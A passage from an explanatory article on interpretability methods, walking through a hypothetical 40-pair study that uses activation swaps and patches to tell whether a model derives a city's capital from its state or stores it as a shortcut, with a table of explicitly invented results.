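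Lenient scoring can also inflate success rates. Shi first counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a short continuation. Shi then also rejected continuations that named the intermediate concept or the old answer, which lowered the accuracy of the unedited Qwen2.5-7B on its own two-hop facts from 54 to 35 percent.

### A worked study with 40 pairs

Suppose a team runs these tests on 40 pairs of cities in different states, including Dallas and Oakland. The model answers the capital question correctly for every city. The team uses 20 other pairs to choose the layer and estimate the directions, and fixes both before the main study.

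The analysis starts with the ceiling and the random edit. To measure the ceiling, the team pastes in the whole vector, which produces the new capital in 38 of 40 pairs (95 percent confidence interval 83 to 99 percent). The random edit never produces it, though the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent. If the ceiling had been low, or the random edit had often worked, the team would have stopped and looked for another layer.

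The team then runs the ordinary state swap, the swap with the capitals removed, the swap of the capital alone, and the patch that brings in everything except the state. Last, it edits the second fact and confirms that the edit works for invented towns. The table gives **invented results** for four imaginary models. Each cell shows the number of pairs in which the answer changed as intended, followed by the 95 percent interval.

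| Edit | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state swap | 37 (80–97%) | 33 (68–91%) | 2 (1–17%) | 37 (80–97%) |
| State swap, capitals removed | 34 (71–93%) | 3 (3–20%) | 2 (1–17%) | 18 (31–60%) |
| Capital swapped alone | 2 (1–17%) | 33 (68–91%) | 1 (0–13%) | 3 (3–20%) |
| Everything except the state | 3 (3–20%) | 35 (74–95%) | 36 (77–96%) | 17 (29–58%) |
| Second fact edited | 33 (68–91%) | 32 (65–89%) | 2 (1–17%) | 33 (68–91%) |

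The results for Model 1 support transformation above the tested layer, because changing the state is enough to change the capital and changing everything else has almost no effect. The team would still have to freeze the later MLPs to find out whether an MLP or an attention head does the lookup.

Model 2 carries a stored capital. The ordinary swap would have been misleading on its own. It worked in 33 pairs, but nearly all of those swaps failed once the team removed the capitals from the directions. The answer also changed to match the edited fact, so an earlier layer probably derived the capital from the state. If the edit had changed only two answers, as it did in Model 3, the stored capital would more likely have come from a shortcut.

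In Model 3, the parts of the vector that encode neither the state nor a stored capital control the answer, as we would expect if the model used a shortcut from the city's identity to the answer. The failed edit of the second fact supports this interpretation, because the same edit worked for the invented towns.

Model 4 remains ambiguous. The swap without the capitals works in fewer than half of the pairs, and so does the patch with everything except the state. Perhaps the model always computes the capital from the state, but the estimated direction captures only part of how it represents the state. Removing the capitals would then weaken the swap, and the "everything else" patch would bring in the part of California's representation that the direction missed. Or perhaps the model computes some capitals late and carries others in a form that the capital directions don't capture. Editing the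 fact doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the answer should follow the edit in both cases.

The team could check whether the two edits work on different pairs. If the state controlled the answer for some cities and the rest of the vector controlled it for others, a mixture of routes would be more likely. But the same pattern could arise if the directions were accurate for some states and inaccurate for others.

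More pairs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which of the two explanations for Model 4 is right. The team can already be confident that removing the capitals weakens the swap in that model. If all 18 successes without the capitals were also successes of the ordinary swap, then 19 pairs changed in one direction and none in the other. With no real difference, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × 0.5¹⁹, or about 1 in 260,000. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but the 40 pairs are drawn from 25 cities and share many of the same states. The team should therefore resample states rather than pairs, which would usually widen the intervals. To choose between the explanations, it would need a better direction for the state, estimated from new prompts, or evidence of which components use that state.
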